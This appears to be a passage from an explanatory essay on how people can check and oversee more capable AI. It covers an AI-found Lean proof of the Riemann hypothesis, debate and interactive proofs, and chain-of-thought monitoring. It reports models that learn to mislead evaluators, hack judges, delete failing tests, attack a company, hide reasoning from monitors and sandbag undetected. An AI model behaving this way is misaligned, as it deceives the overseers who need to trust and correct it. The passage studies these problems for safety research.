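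Mathematicians understood an earlier AI proof much faster. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI announced 377 mathematical results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. This is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis because it allows zeros off the line, but it keeps them a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. Less than two weeks later, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had already unpacked the proof. The number theorist Alexander Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł, who were both studying the proof, had a head start because they had pioneered some of its techniques.

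### Beyond people, or not yet digested?

If people could not understand the full Riemann proof, it would be the first clear example of the limit that Yampolskiy predicts. So far, the evidence suggests that they can. Landymore quotes Alpöge as saying "I bet most is unnecessary in the end", and most of the proof's original length did turn out to be unnecessary. The proof also divides into parts that people can name and study separately, which is how mathematicians follow other long arguments.

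The Riemann proof doesn't seem to depend on alien concepts either. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador used software to sort the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof ranged the most widely, with steps in 12 fields, and 29% of the links between steps joined two different fields. Zador adds that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, it needed no new kind of mathematics. He stresses that he isn't a mathematician and that the sorting was automatic, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But they suggest an ordinary reason why the proof is hard to follow: no one person has mastered everything it uses.

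Mathematicians have replaced long proofs with short ones before. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini published a 500-page argument that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree. Most mathematicians ignored the argument, which had a gap. Niels Henrik Abel proved the result in six pages in 1824.

However, Dehaye, a mathematician who was working on his own shorter version, found that progress on the readable edition had nearly stopped by 27 November. Contributors had made more than 2,000 further changes since its release, but had reduced the number of definitions and results behind the final theorem by only 1.5%. He thinks another big reduction will take a new idea. The hard estimate may contain a step that depends on a great many facts at once and that no better concept would simplify, but nobody has identified one.

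People show that they understand why a result is right by applying the reasons to a new case. Within ten days of the release, the company Axiom had extended the method to a broader version of the hypothesis that covers whole families of number systems, though its result depended on three published theorems that it had not formalised. This shows that the method works beyond the original problem, but it is weaker evidence that any person understands the method because, as McBurnett notes, AI did much of the work on this and the other follow-up projects. It would be better evidence if a number theorist could say, without running anything, which related problems the method will solve and where it will fail.

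### What people still have to read

A proof checker can establish that a proof proves its statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. Someone could formally define the "Riemann hypothesis" as the claim that every zero with real part ½ has real part ½. A computer would verify the proof immediately, but the result would be worthless.

For the Riemann proof, people have to read about twenty lines, which *The Twenty Lines*, by Artificial Wasteland, goes through clause by clause. The central statement comes from Mathlib and predates the proof. In words, any complex number at which the zeta function is zero has real part ½, unless that number is 1 or a negative even number. Without the exception for negative even numbers, the statement would be false, because the zeta function is zero at −2, whose real part is −2.

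The clause about the number 1 has a stranger history. As *s* approaches 1, the zeta function grows without limit, so mathematicians say it has no value there. But in Lean every function must have a value everywhere, and Lean sets 1/0 equal to 0. As a result, the version of the zeta function in Mathlib, which David Loeffler and Michael Stoll describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), has an accidental value at 1 of about −0.977. When Loeffler first announced a formal statement of the hypothesis, it did not exclude 1, and Buzzard and another mathematician, Jordan Ellenberg, noticed the problem. If the accidental value had been 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero off the line, making the formal "Riemann hypothesis" false. Because the value isn't 0, the omission was harmless and the clause makes no difference.

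Experts had studied this line closely before anyone had a proof. They had less time to study the release's own statements about the generalised hypothesis, which covers a larger family of functions. The meaning of any statement also depends on definitions elsewhere in the library. The original proof and the shortened one use different versions of Mathlib, and Artificial Wasteland quotes Sutherland as saying that nobody has formally checked that the two versions are equivalent. Their top-level definitions match, so a serious difference seems unlikely, but settling the matter requires another formal check or someone who understands the definitions.

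A mathematician can read twenty lines instead of 17 million and understand exactly what Claude proved without following how, which no dog has ever been able to do with its owner. But this works only if the mathematician has every concept in the statement. If a superintelligence proved a theorem about objects that people had no concept of, the checkers would work just as well, but people would know only that a string of symbols followed from the axioms, without knowing what the symbols meant.

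### When the explanation is for a different proof

A verified result can also come with an explanation that the check does not cover. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It showed that an outside force can drive a fluid's speed to infinity in a finite time. OpenAI provided a written proof and a Lean proof. In October, Alexander Bastounis's team of three (listed by Torres as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen) showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one.

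They argue more generally that when an AI translates a written proof into Lean, a successful check may establish nothing about the written argument. For example, a written proof might go from A to B to C, with a mistake in the step to B. The translating AI might fail to formalise that step and find its own way from A to C. The checker would correctly pass the Lean proof, and C would be true. But someone who studied the written proof would learn a false explanation of why C is true, and the check would make them more confident in it. The mismatch does not make OpenAI's theorem false, but people who want to learn from the written proof have to check it separately.

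Alpöge's release avoided this problem by having no written proof. The problem returns with the guides that people and AI systems have since produced, because readers need some way to tell whether a guide describes what the Lean code does. Naskręcki's atlas deals with this by linking each step to particular lines of the code. Outside mathematics, an AI could similarly give a correct answer along with reasons that played no part in reaching it (see "Interpretability: reading what a model writes and computes").

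### Whether a machine check gives knowledge

Some philosophers think the Lean proof falls short of being a proof. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that proofs have historically been intelligible and shareable, and that they need both qualities to justify mathematical beliefs. A mathematician who reads a proof gains a reason to believe the theorem that doesn't depend on anyone's testimony, because in principle she can check it all herself. Nobody can do that with 17 million lines of Lean, so she has to trust the software and the people who ran it.

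People on the other side regard the machine check as the best evidence anyone could have. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, points out that the proof could be wrong only if several independent checkers were all wrong. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the proof to stand for a similar reason, but said that mathematicians would not be satisfied with it and that distilling the ideas would take years.

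De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that mathematicians' proofs often have gaps and small mistakes, so readable proofs are less reliable than their ideal might suggest. On the same day as Alpöge's proof, which worked but which mathematicians could not read, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a readable 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems. About ninety people and their coding agents then translated the draft into Lean, found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument rested on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself, as McBurnett relates.

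The appeal to testimony is weaker than it looks. De Toffoli and Duede grant that mathematicians already trust each other for results outside their own specialities. Anyone with enough computing power can also rerun the checks with Rubinstein's published scripts. Someone who does so relies on a machine, but so do people who multiply two eight-digit numbers on a calculator, and it would be odd to say that they don't know the answer. Through the Lean check, people know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and probably know it more firmly than most of them know theorems they learned from textbooks. De Toffoli and Duede are right that something important is missing, but it is comprehension rather than knowledge. Whether the word "proof" should require comprehension is a separate question, which affects prizes and journals more than it affects what anyone knows.

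### Generating proofs and digesting them

Three months earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had written in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) that the world might soon have a verified proof of a major result that no human understood well enough to explain. He describes solving a problem as a series of stages. Someone generates a proof, someone verifies it, and someone writes it up so that others can follow it. Other mathematicians then digest it, absorbing the ideas and using them in their own work. Finally, the result enters the textbooks in its natural form, with "its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao calls this last stage canonicalisation and considers it the most valuable.

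When only people could find proofs, the stages mostly happened together, because anyone who could generate a proof of a hard theorem usually understood it. AI has sped up generation and verification much more than the other stages. Torres reports that on the day of Alpöge's release, Tao compared three new AI-assisted results by how well digested they were. One proof was readable, one was readable but incomplete, and the Riemann proof existed only in Lean.

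Better writing by AI would help, but Tao doubts it would be enough. He finds that AI systems often dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the interesting ones. Even a polished proof can be hard to learn from if it makes the difficult steps look as easy as the routine ones. In a human paper, readers can see where the author struggled from an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma. Tao includes a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that he covered in frustrated notes when he was young. He says he came to understand how Bourgain thought by fighting through such papers.

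This affects the dog comparison even if humans could understand every proof. OpenAI announced 377 results on a single day. If specialists need weeks to understand one important proof and machines produce hundreds in that time, people will understand a shrinking share of what machines have proved. Ted Chiang wrote a story about scientists in roughly this position, reduced to interpreting discoveries made by others far more capable (see "Brain-computer interfaces and the bandwidth argument"). AI systems may help people understand proofs faster, as they already have with the Riemann proof, but people would still have to do their own learning. Mathematicians can choose which proofs to study, and can safely leave the rest unstudied as long as the checks are sound.

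### Why mathematics is the easy case

Mathematics suits this kind of reliance unusually well. People can state exactly what they want to know, each step of a proof follows a fixed rule, and checking a proof takes little work compared with finding it. Success in mathematics may therefore extend to other areas where people can test results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the methods should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test".

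Software can be checked almost as conclusively as mathematics when its users can specify exactly what a program must do. Medical treatments are harder to check. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see that it relieved pain. A randomised trial can likewise show that a drug designed by a superintelligence lowers blood pressure, even if nobody knows why. But a trial takes months or years, gives only a probable answer, and may miss harms that the researchers didn't think to measure or that appear after it ends.

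Most plans and policies are even harder to verify. Suppose a city asks a superintelligence to reduce traffic deaths. The council could state the goal exactly, as fewer than ten deaths a year, but a plan that banned all driving would meet it. Adding conditions about travel times, cost and air quality would help, but the council would still have to list everything it cares about, much as Conitzer's ants would have to forbid anteater farms without having the concept of one. Even if the council stated its goal perfectly, it would still need to know whether the plan would achieve it. A proof could show only that the plan works in a mathematical model of the city, and people would then have to judge whether the model resembles the city closely enough.

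That judgement requires reasons, so the council would have to question the system about its plan, which is the idea behind debate and interactive proofs (see "How a weaker judge can question a stronger mind"). The council could also try the plan in one neighbourhood first. Some decisions can't be tested on a small scale, such as whether to release an engineered organism that cannot be recalled.

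## How a weaker judge can question a stronger mind

The council that asked for a traffic plan could question the superintelligence about it. But if getting the plan approved served the system's own goals, it could have a plausible answer for everything, and the council would be no better able to judge the answers than to judge the plan. The council needs a way of questioning that exposes false answers even from a system much cleverer than its members. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that let a weaker judge supervise a more capable system. Some of the ideas behind them come from the theory of computation and are older than language models.

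### Two balls and a coin toss

A colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him. His friend says that one is red and the other green, but he suspects she is making it up. He shows her the balls, one in each hand, then hides them under a table and tosses a coin out of her sight. If it lands heads, he swaps the balls. He then shows them to her again and asks whether he swapped them.

If the colours differ, the friend will be right every time because she only has to look, but if the balls are identical, she has to guess and will be right half the time. One correct answer therefore means little, but someone who is guessing has only a one in four chance of being right twice in a row and a one in eight chance of being right three times. The chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is (½)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. If the friend gets all twenty right, the man has excellent evidence that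 the balls differ, although they still look identical to him.

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced this kind of questioning, called an interactive proof, in 1985. It must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the questioner of a true claim, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince the questioner of a false one, except with some small probability. Soundness doesn't depend on how clever the prover is, so a superintelligence that falsely claimed that two identical balls were different would still have an even chance of failing each round.

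The test depends on the coin staying secret. If the man smiles slightly whenever he has swapped the balls, a bluffer who notices will pass every round, and a superintelligence might be very good at noticing. The test also shows the man only that his friend can tell the balls apart, not how she does it. She could be looking at a scratch on one of them.

### How far such questioning can reach

In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund and others, proved that interactive proofs can settle exactly those problems a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes. In this theorem, known as IP = PSPACE, "limited" means that the memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. One such problem is who would win a game of Go under perfect play, on a board of any size, with a cap on the number of moves. Working through every possible game could take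 longer than the age of the universe, but the computer has to remember only the game it is currently trying. By Shamir's theorem, an untrusted prover who knew the answer could convince a much weaker questioner in a conversation of manageable length.

The method turns claims into formulas and tests them at random points. For example, the formulas *x*² + 1 and 3*x* − 1 give the same value only when *x* is 1 or 2. If a prover substitutes one for the other and the questioner tries a random whole number from one to a million, the questioner has a two-in-a-million chance of missing the substitution. The full proof expresses the original question as a sum with an astronomical number of terms, then uses a series of such tests to reduce the sum to a single calculation that the questioner can do.

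The theorem assumes a prover with unlimited computing power, which no real system has. A superintelligence might therefore be unable to prove some true answers, but this limit wouldn't help it pass off false ones. The questioner has to follow the procedure exactly and make random choices that the prover can't predict. The question also needs an exact mathematical definition, and the council has no such definition of a good plan.

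### Narrowing a dispute to one step

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method that also works in ordinary language. Two equally strong AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. One can win only if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal relies on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

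Suppose Alice, one of the systems, says that there are seven prime numbers from 1 to 16. There are six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Her opponent, Bob, asks her to split the total, and she says there are four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob disputes the three, so Alice splits it into one from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob disputes the two, so she splits it into one from 13 to 14 and one from 15 to 16. Bob disputes the last of these, and Alice has to say that 15 is prime. The judge divides 15 by 3, and Alice loses.

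The judge only had to add small numbers and check one candidate. Wherever Alice puts the extra prime, her count for one of the halves must be wrong, and Bob can follow the error down to a single number. For the primes up to a million, twenty halvings would be enough.

Debates in words can narrow in a similar way. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge hears only the line of argument that the two sides think will decide the matter, not everything they could say about beaches and weather.

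To estimate how much this could achieve, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program that must finish in a reasonable time. Alone, the program can answer only fairly easy questions. With one stronger system to propose answers, it can also answer questions whose answers are easy to check, such as factoring. With two systems that debate perfectly for as many rounds as needed, it can answer any question in PSPACE, the same class as in Shamir's theorem. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge could read very little of the debate. In theory, doubling the length of the question adds only a fixed number of bits for the judge to inspect.

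Irving and colleagues call these results analogies, because real debaters make mistakes and real judges have prejudices. They also ran a small test in which the judge, an image-recognition program, saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. The judge identified 59.4% of digits correctly from random pixels, and 88.9% when an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The liar had to name a false digit in advance and stick to it. When the liar could change its answer, the judge's accuracy fell to 74.4%.

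### When neither side can find the flaw

Bob beat Alice because he could find the half that contained her lie. But sometimes he can know that she lied without being able to find the lie. A fast test can show that a number several hundred digits long is not prime without revealing its factors. For the hardest such numbers, no publicly known method finds the factors quickly on an ordinary computer. Alice could call one of these numbers prime, divide all the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and claim that each range contains no factor. At least one of those claims is false, but neither debater can tell which. Bob will probably challenge a true one, and Alice can divide whichever range he picks in the same way.

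*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem and notes that it arose by itself in earlier experiments. In the paper's solution, Alice still breaks her argument into parts, but Bob now states how probable he thinks each part is. Alice then picks a part and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller and smaller parts until a human can judge one directly, and Alice earns points for the errors she correctly identifies.

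In the simplest version of the factoring example, exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor. Bob gives each range a one-in-ten chance of containing it, which fits his certainty that Alice is wrong overall. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so whichever range she picks, Bob's estimate will usually be off by only a tenth, and if she repeats the trick, by a hundredth. She gains almost nothing from hiding a flaw that she can't find herself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can hold off a dishonest Alice on average, using not much more computation than she does.

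This protection can also make an honest Alice lose, because Bob can defeat a correct argument by casting a little doubt on many of its parts. He can't do this if the conclusion is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts make little difference to it. For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, and a sixth of all the studies turn out to be worthless, most of the remaining studies still show that it works. A conclusion that needs hundreds of uncertain steps to be right at once is not stable, so the method rejects it even if it is true. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found that the original definition of stability made the main theorem wrong, and a version from July 2026 corrects it.

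### Debates before real judges

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises findings from 2023 and 2024 that judges were less accurate with one adviser than with two debaters when the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Human judges often went wrong because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

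*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that some of debate's early success came from giving the debaters information that the judge lacked. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, but the debaters may have helped mainly by quoting it. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that debate helped little or not at all when the judge could see everything. The council's problem is closer to this second case, because the council could read every page of the plan and still not see what was wrong with it.

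Elasky and colleagues used programming problems and visual puzzles with known answers. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged. In three of five pairings, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic was hardly better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Competition may also be the wrong format for very weak judges. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers who worked through their disagreement step by step helped the weakest AI judges more than debaters did, by 6.3% on average, but stronger judges did slightly better with debate. That comparison used only one pair of advisers.

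People have now judged debates between much stronger models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 507 people answered questions about unfamiliar developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half began with a false belief about the topic. Judges who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%, while those who questioned a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%. There were two options, so random guessing would have scored about 50%, and part of the debate judges' improvement could have come from guessing again. Small groups did better when they pooled their verdicts and gave more weight to confident members, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%, but discussing the debate afterwards brought no further improvement.

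AI judges had mixed results in the same research. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

Human judges also respond to style. For *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues asked 369 people to judge AI-written debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, fallacies, extra length or repeated appeals to early information. These techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. Ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect, because the study included only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI models, but a superintelligence trying to win would also choose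 rhetoric that worked.

### Measuring the gap

None of these experiments involved a judge as far behind the debaters as a human might be behind a superintelligence. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate what happens as the gap grows. They measured the gap in Elo points, the units of chess ratings, where a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games out of eleven. For general ability, they used a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They then had models play four games, each between an overseer and a model trying to defeat it.

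They estimated from the results how often oversight would succeed when the overseer was 400 points behind in general ability. The rate was 13.5% for Mafia, a party game in which players try to identify a hidden killer, 10.0% for finding sabotage in computer code, and 9.4% for stopping a simulated escape from an AI company. It was highest for debate, at 51.7%, but a judge who picked a side at random would be right 50% of the time.

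These estimates already account for an overseer using intermediate models, each supervising a slightly stronger one. This works only if every step succeeds, and ten steps that are each 95% reliable would all succeed about 60% of the time. A gap of 400 points is also small compared with AlphaGo Zero's lead of nearly 1,300 over the best human Go rating, though ratings in different games aren't strictly comparable.

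The estimates come from curves fitted to models that are now old, and the misbehaving models had been told to misbehave. Encouragingly, more capable judges did better in the main debate test, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. If that held for much stronger debaters, improving the judge would help more than we would expect from Engels and colleagues' overall figure.

### Answers that win approval without being right

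Judges' mistakes do more damage when developers train a system on those judges' verdicts, because the system can learn to produce whatever the judges mistakenly approve. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that rewards a model for answers people are likely to approve. In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to check each answer about a long passage, and in the other, ten students had ten minutes to check each program.

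After training, evaluators approved the models' answers about passages 6 to 9 percentage points more often and their programs 14 points more often, but the models were barely more accurate. Evaluators accepted wrong answers about passages 24.1 points more often than before, and wrong programs 18.3 points more often. Without being told to mislead anyone, the models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people usually try. The models were small, and the time limits were strict. Evaluators with more time might have caught more mistakes.

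Later experiments found the same pattern with AI judges. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school mathematics, rewarding them when a fixed judge accepted their solutions. In one case the judge's acceptance rate rose from 57% to 91% while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. A stronger judge accepted one solution that was correct until it added 5, 8 and 28 to make 31. Better judges were harder to fool, but with only 12 combinations of model and judge, Wang couldn't tell whether the size of the gap between them had a separate effect.

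Debate can reduce the problem. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on harder mathematics with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge, and it did so about 90% of the time before training was a third complete. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. When a critic argued against each solution, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%.

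Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to fool the judge unless the rules restrain them. They also warn that their judge and debaters had similar designs and training data, whereas humans and a superintelligence would not.

### What a dog would need

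Dogs see red and green poorly, so a dog is in much the same position as the man with the two balls, but it couldn't use his test. It would have to understand that his friend was making a claim that might be false, and it would need some rule of evidence, such as that twenty correct answers in a row are unlikely to be luck. To judge a debate, it would have to follow an objection to one part of an argument and see how the whole depended on that part, and without language it couldn't ask about the part it doubted.

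Humans have all of these abilities, and can sometimes apply them to ideas they don't understand. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long in a field that is new to the judge. Someone who has never heard of a "functor" can still check whether a conclusion about functors follows from three premises that both sides accept. This works when the rules for using a concept are exact, but is much less reliable when experts apply the concept by judgement. The complexity argument implies that above some level of judging ability, the debaters' strength becomes the main limit on what debate can settle. Irving and colleagues leave open whether people are above that level, and a final score of 57.6% on questions with two options isn't enough to show whether they are.

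The council's chances of catching a flaw in the plan would depend heavily on the kind of flaw. If a rival system's objection is that closing a certain bridge will delay ambulances, the debate can narrow to the travel time on one street, and a councillor can drive it to check. If the objection is that four hundred small changes will together make the city lonelier, there may be no single fact to check. The council could then look for other evidence, such as what the planning system wrote and computed while drawing up the plan (see "Interpretability: reading what a model writes and computes").

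## Interpretability: reading what a model writes and computes

A language model that drew up the council's traffic plan would write out some of its reasoning in ordinary words before presenting the plan, and its developers could save every number the network computed. Interpretability is the study of what a neural network represents and computes internally, in terms people can use. The written reasoning is much easier to read than the numbers, but it doesn't always match the computation that produces the plan.

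### Why models reason in writing

A language model's chain of thought is the text it writes while working towards an answer. To choose each token (a word or part of a word), the model passes lists of numbers through a fixed series of layers, each of which works on the results of the one before. A network with 100 layers can therefore carry out only about 100 steps in a row before it has to produce a token. If a calculation needs more steps in a row, the model has to write intermediate results into the text and read them back when it computes later tokens, much as people do when they multiply two large numbers on paper.

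On hard enough problems, a model has to write out at least part of its reasoning. It could do so in a private code, but models learn to write from human text, and so far they have mostly reasoned in language people can read.

In July 2025, about forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere published a position paper on monitoring models' chains of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) calls this a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. A monitor, usually another AI model, would read the chain of thought and flag signs of bad intentions. The researchers cautioned that such monitoring "is imperfect and allows some misbehavior to go unnoticed" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). They also pointed out that experts don't fully understand why models reason this way or how long they will continue to.

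Chains of thought have already helped people understand a real incident. In July 2026, several of OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face without authorisation. Peter Wildeford, a policy researcher, believes that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*). OpenAI has said that its monitoring system would probably have caught the attack if it had been running at the time (Davies and Bearman, 2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*).

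### When the writing leaves out the cause

Davies and Bearman list five conditions for this kind of monitoring to work. The model must need to write its reasoning down, people must be able to read the text, and the text must match what the network computed. The monitor must notice harmful behaviour, and the chain of thought must reveal more than the model's actions alone.

Researchers often test whether a model's chain of thought matches its computation by planting a hint. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a remark that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the remark probably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought would mention it. In Anthropic's 2025 tests of this kind, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints in 25% of the cases where it used them, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%. These percentages depend on the test, since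 *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) found that faithfulness varies with where and how researchers deliver the hint.

A chain of thought can be unfaithful and still be useful to a monitor. Suppose a model never mentions the professor's remark but writes that it will delete a failing test so that its code appears to work. The text omits one cause of the model's behaviour but reveals the cheating, which is what the monitor most needs to know. A chain of thought could also record every step truthfully in a notation that the monitor can't follow. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) therefore argues that developers need to show separately that the text reflects the computation and that a monitor can learn what it needs from the text.

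*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways in which monitoring fails. The text may lack the information the monitor needs, the information may be there but hard to understand, or the monitor may misjudge a clear statement. A better monitor can fix the third problem and perhaps the second, but not the first. The researchers trained models to write chains of thought that made their behaviour easier to predict. This worked in several settings, but they don't yet know whether the improvement would survive further training or hold for a model that was trying to evade the monitor.

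Training can also make monitoring less reliable. Davies and Bearman warn that if developers penalise a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to stop writing them down but carry on with the behaviour. The monitor would then raise fewer alarms, and the developers could wrongly conclude that the behaviour had stopped.

### What changed in 2026

The clearest evidence that models' chains of thought are becoming less informative comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). It reports that a monitor could learn less from Astra's chain of thought than from that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought that left out or toned down relevant evidence, and sometimes wrote almost nothing. In one set of impossible programming tasks, Sol tended to write openly that it was bypassing a restriction, while Astra often described the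 same trick as normal code organisation. In a set of health questions, a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave reasons that looked independent of that opinion. However, Astra's final answers cited the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did.

Astra can also control what its chain of thought looks like. OpenAI gave models ordinary test questions with an added instruction about how to reason, such as avoiding certain words. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9%, Sol in 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. In one case, Astra was told to name the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" while thinking about anything else. It wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and a mug near a window, then gave the right answer. Recalling one fact takes little reasoning, so the network could do it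 without writing out any steps.

That example also suggests a limit on what Astra can hide. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal reasoning it needed for a hard task inside unrelated text. But when testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and just learning that a monitor was present sometimes made it write much less. In a sabotage test, a specialised monitor that saw both Astra's actions and its reasoning caught nearly all the sabotage. OpenAI stresses that most of these results come from tests in which people told the model to evade monitors, and that Astra respected safety restrictions more often than Sol did.

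The monitor's advantage on hard tasks may not last, because a task is hard in this sense only if the model can't do it silently, without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reports that Astra can do many more tasks than earlier models with no chain of thought. It cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of such tasks, measured by how long they take people, may have grown about tenfold. Other companies have noticed similar problems. Davies and Bearman quote Google DeepMind describing its Gemini 4 Argon model as "more challenging" to monitor than earlier ones, although its chain of thought remained legible. A superintelligence might be able to do silently almost anything that a human would need to write down.

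Changes to network design could speed this up. In an ordinary network, the numbers pass through each layer once before the model writes a token, while in a looped transformer they pass through the same block of layers several times. Ten passes through a block of ten layers would allow about 100 steps before the model writes anything. Kahn cites studies in which such designs matched ordinary ones while using 50% to 90% less computing power, which gives companies a strong reason to adopt them.

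The Information, a technology publication, reported before Astra's release that OpenAI had used this design for part of the network. Kahn writes that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues replied that the company had limited its use to keep the model's reasoning legible. Some critics worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the design further. OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that the design didn't cause Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, which increased especially during training by trial and reward. If that is correct, banning looped transformers would not solve the problem, because training that makes models more capable may also make their writing less revealing.

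### From numbers to features

The numbers a network computes at a given layer for a given token are its activations. Developers can record all of them, and researchers first hoped that each number would stand for one concept. This sometimes happened in early image-recognition networks. Dario Amodei's essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) describes units that responded to cars or to wheels. In language models, researchers found that most units responded to many unrelated words and ideas.

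Amodei, who runs Anthropic, explains the jumble by superposition, which lets a network represent more concepts than it has units. For example, a network with only two units could represent three concepts by using (1, 0) for "dog", (0, 1) for "debt" and (−1, −1) for "winter". An activation of (0, 3) would mean a strong "debt", and (−2, −2) would mean "winter". Neither unit stands for a single concept, but anyone who knows the three directions can read the activation, as long as few concepts are present at once. If all three were equally strong, they would cancel out to (0, 0).

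Nobody tells researchers the directions in a real network, so they use a second, simpler network called a sparse autoencoder to find them. Write *h* for the list of activations. The autoencoder learns a large collection of directions *d*₁, *d*₂, *d*₃ and so on, and tries to rebuild each activation as a sum:

*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

The numbers *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ measure how strongly each direction is present. Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding *h* accurately and for keeping nearly all of these strengths at zero. The second condition forces the autoencoder to describe each activation with a few directions that recur across many texts. Researchers call these directions features.

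To find out what a feature means, a person or an AI system reads the passages where it is strongest and looks for what they have in common. Amodei mentions a feature for music that expresses discontent and another for literal or figurative hesitation. Researchers can check such an interpretation by changing the feature's strength and seeing whether the model's output changes to match. When Anthropic amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude wrote about the bridge in unrelated conversations.

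Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model from 2024, but Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. The rebuilt activations also differ somewhat from the originals, and it is hard to know whether the lost part matters.

### Following 36 plus 59 through a network

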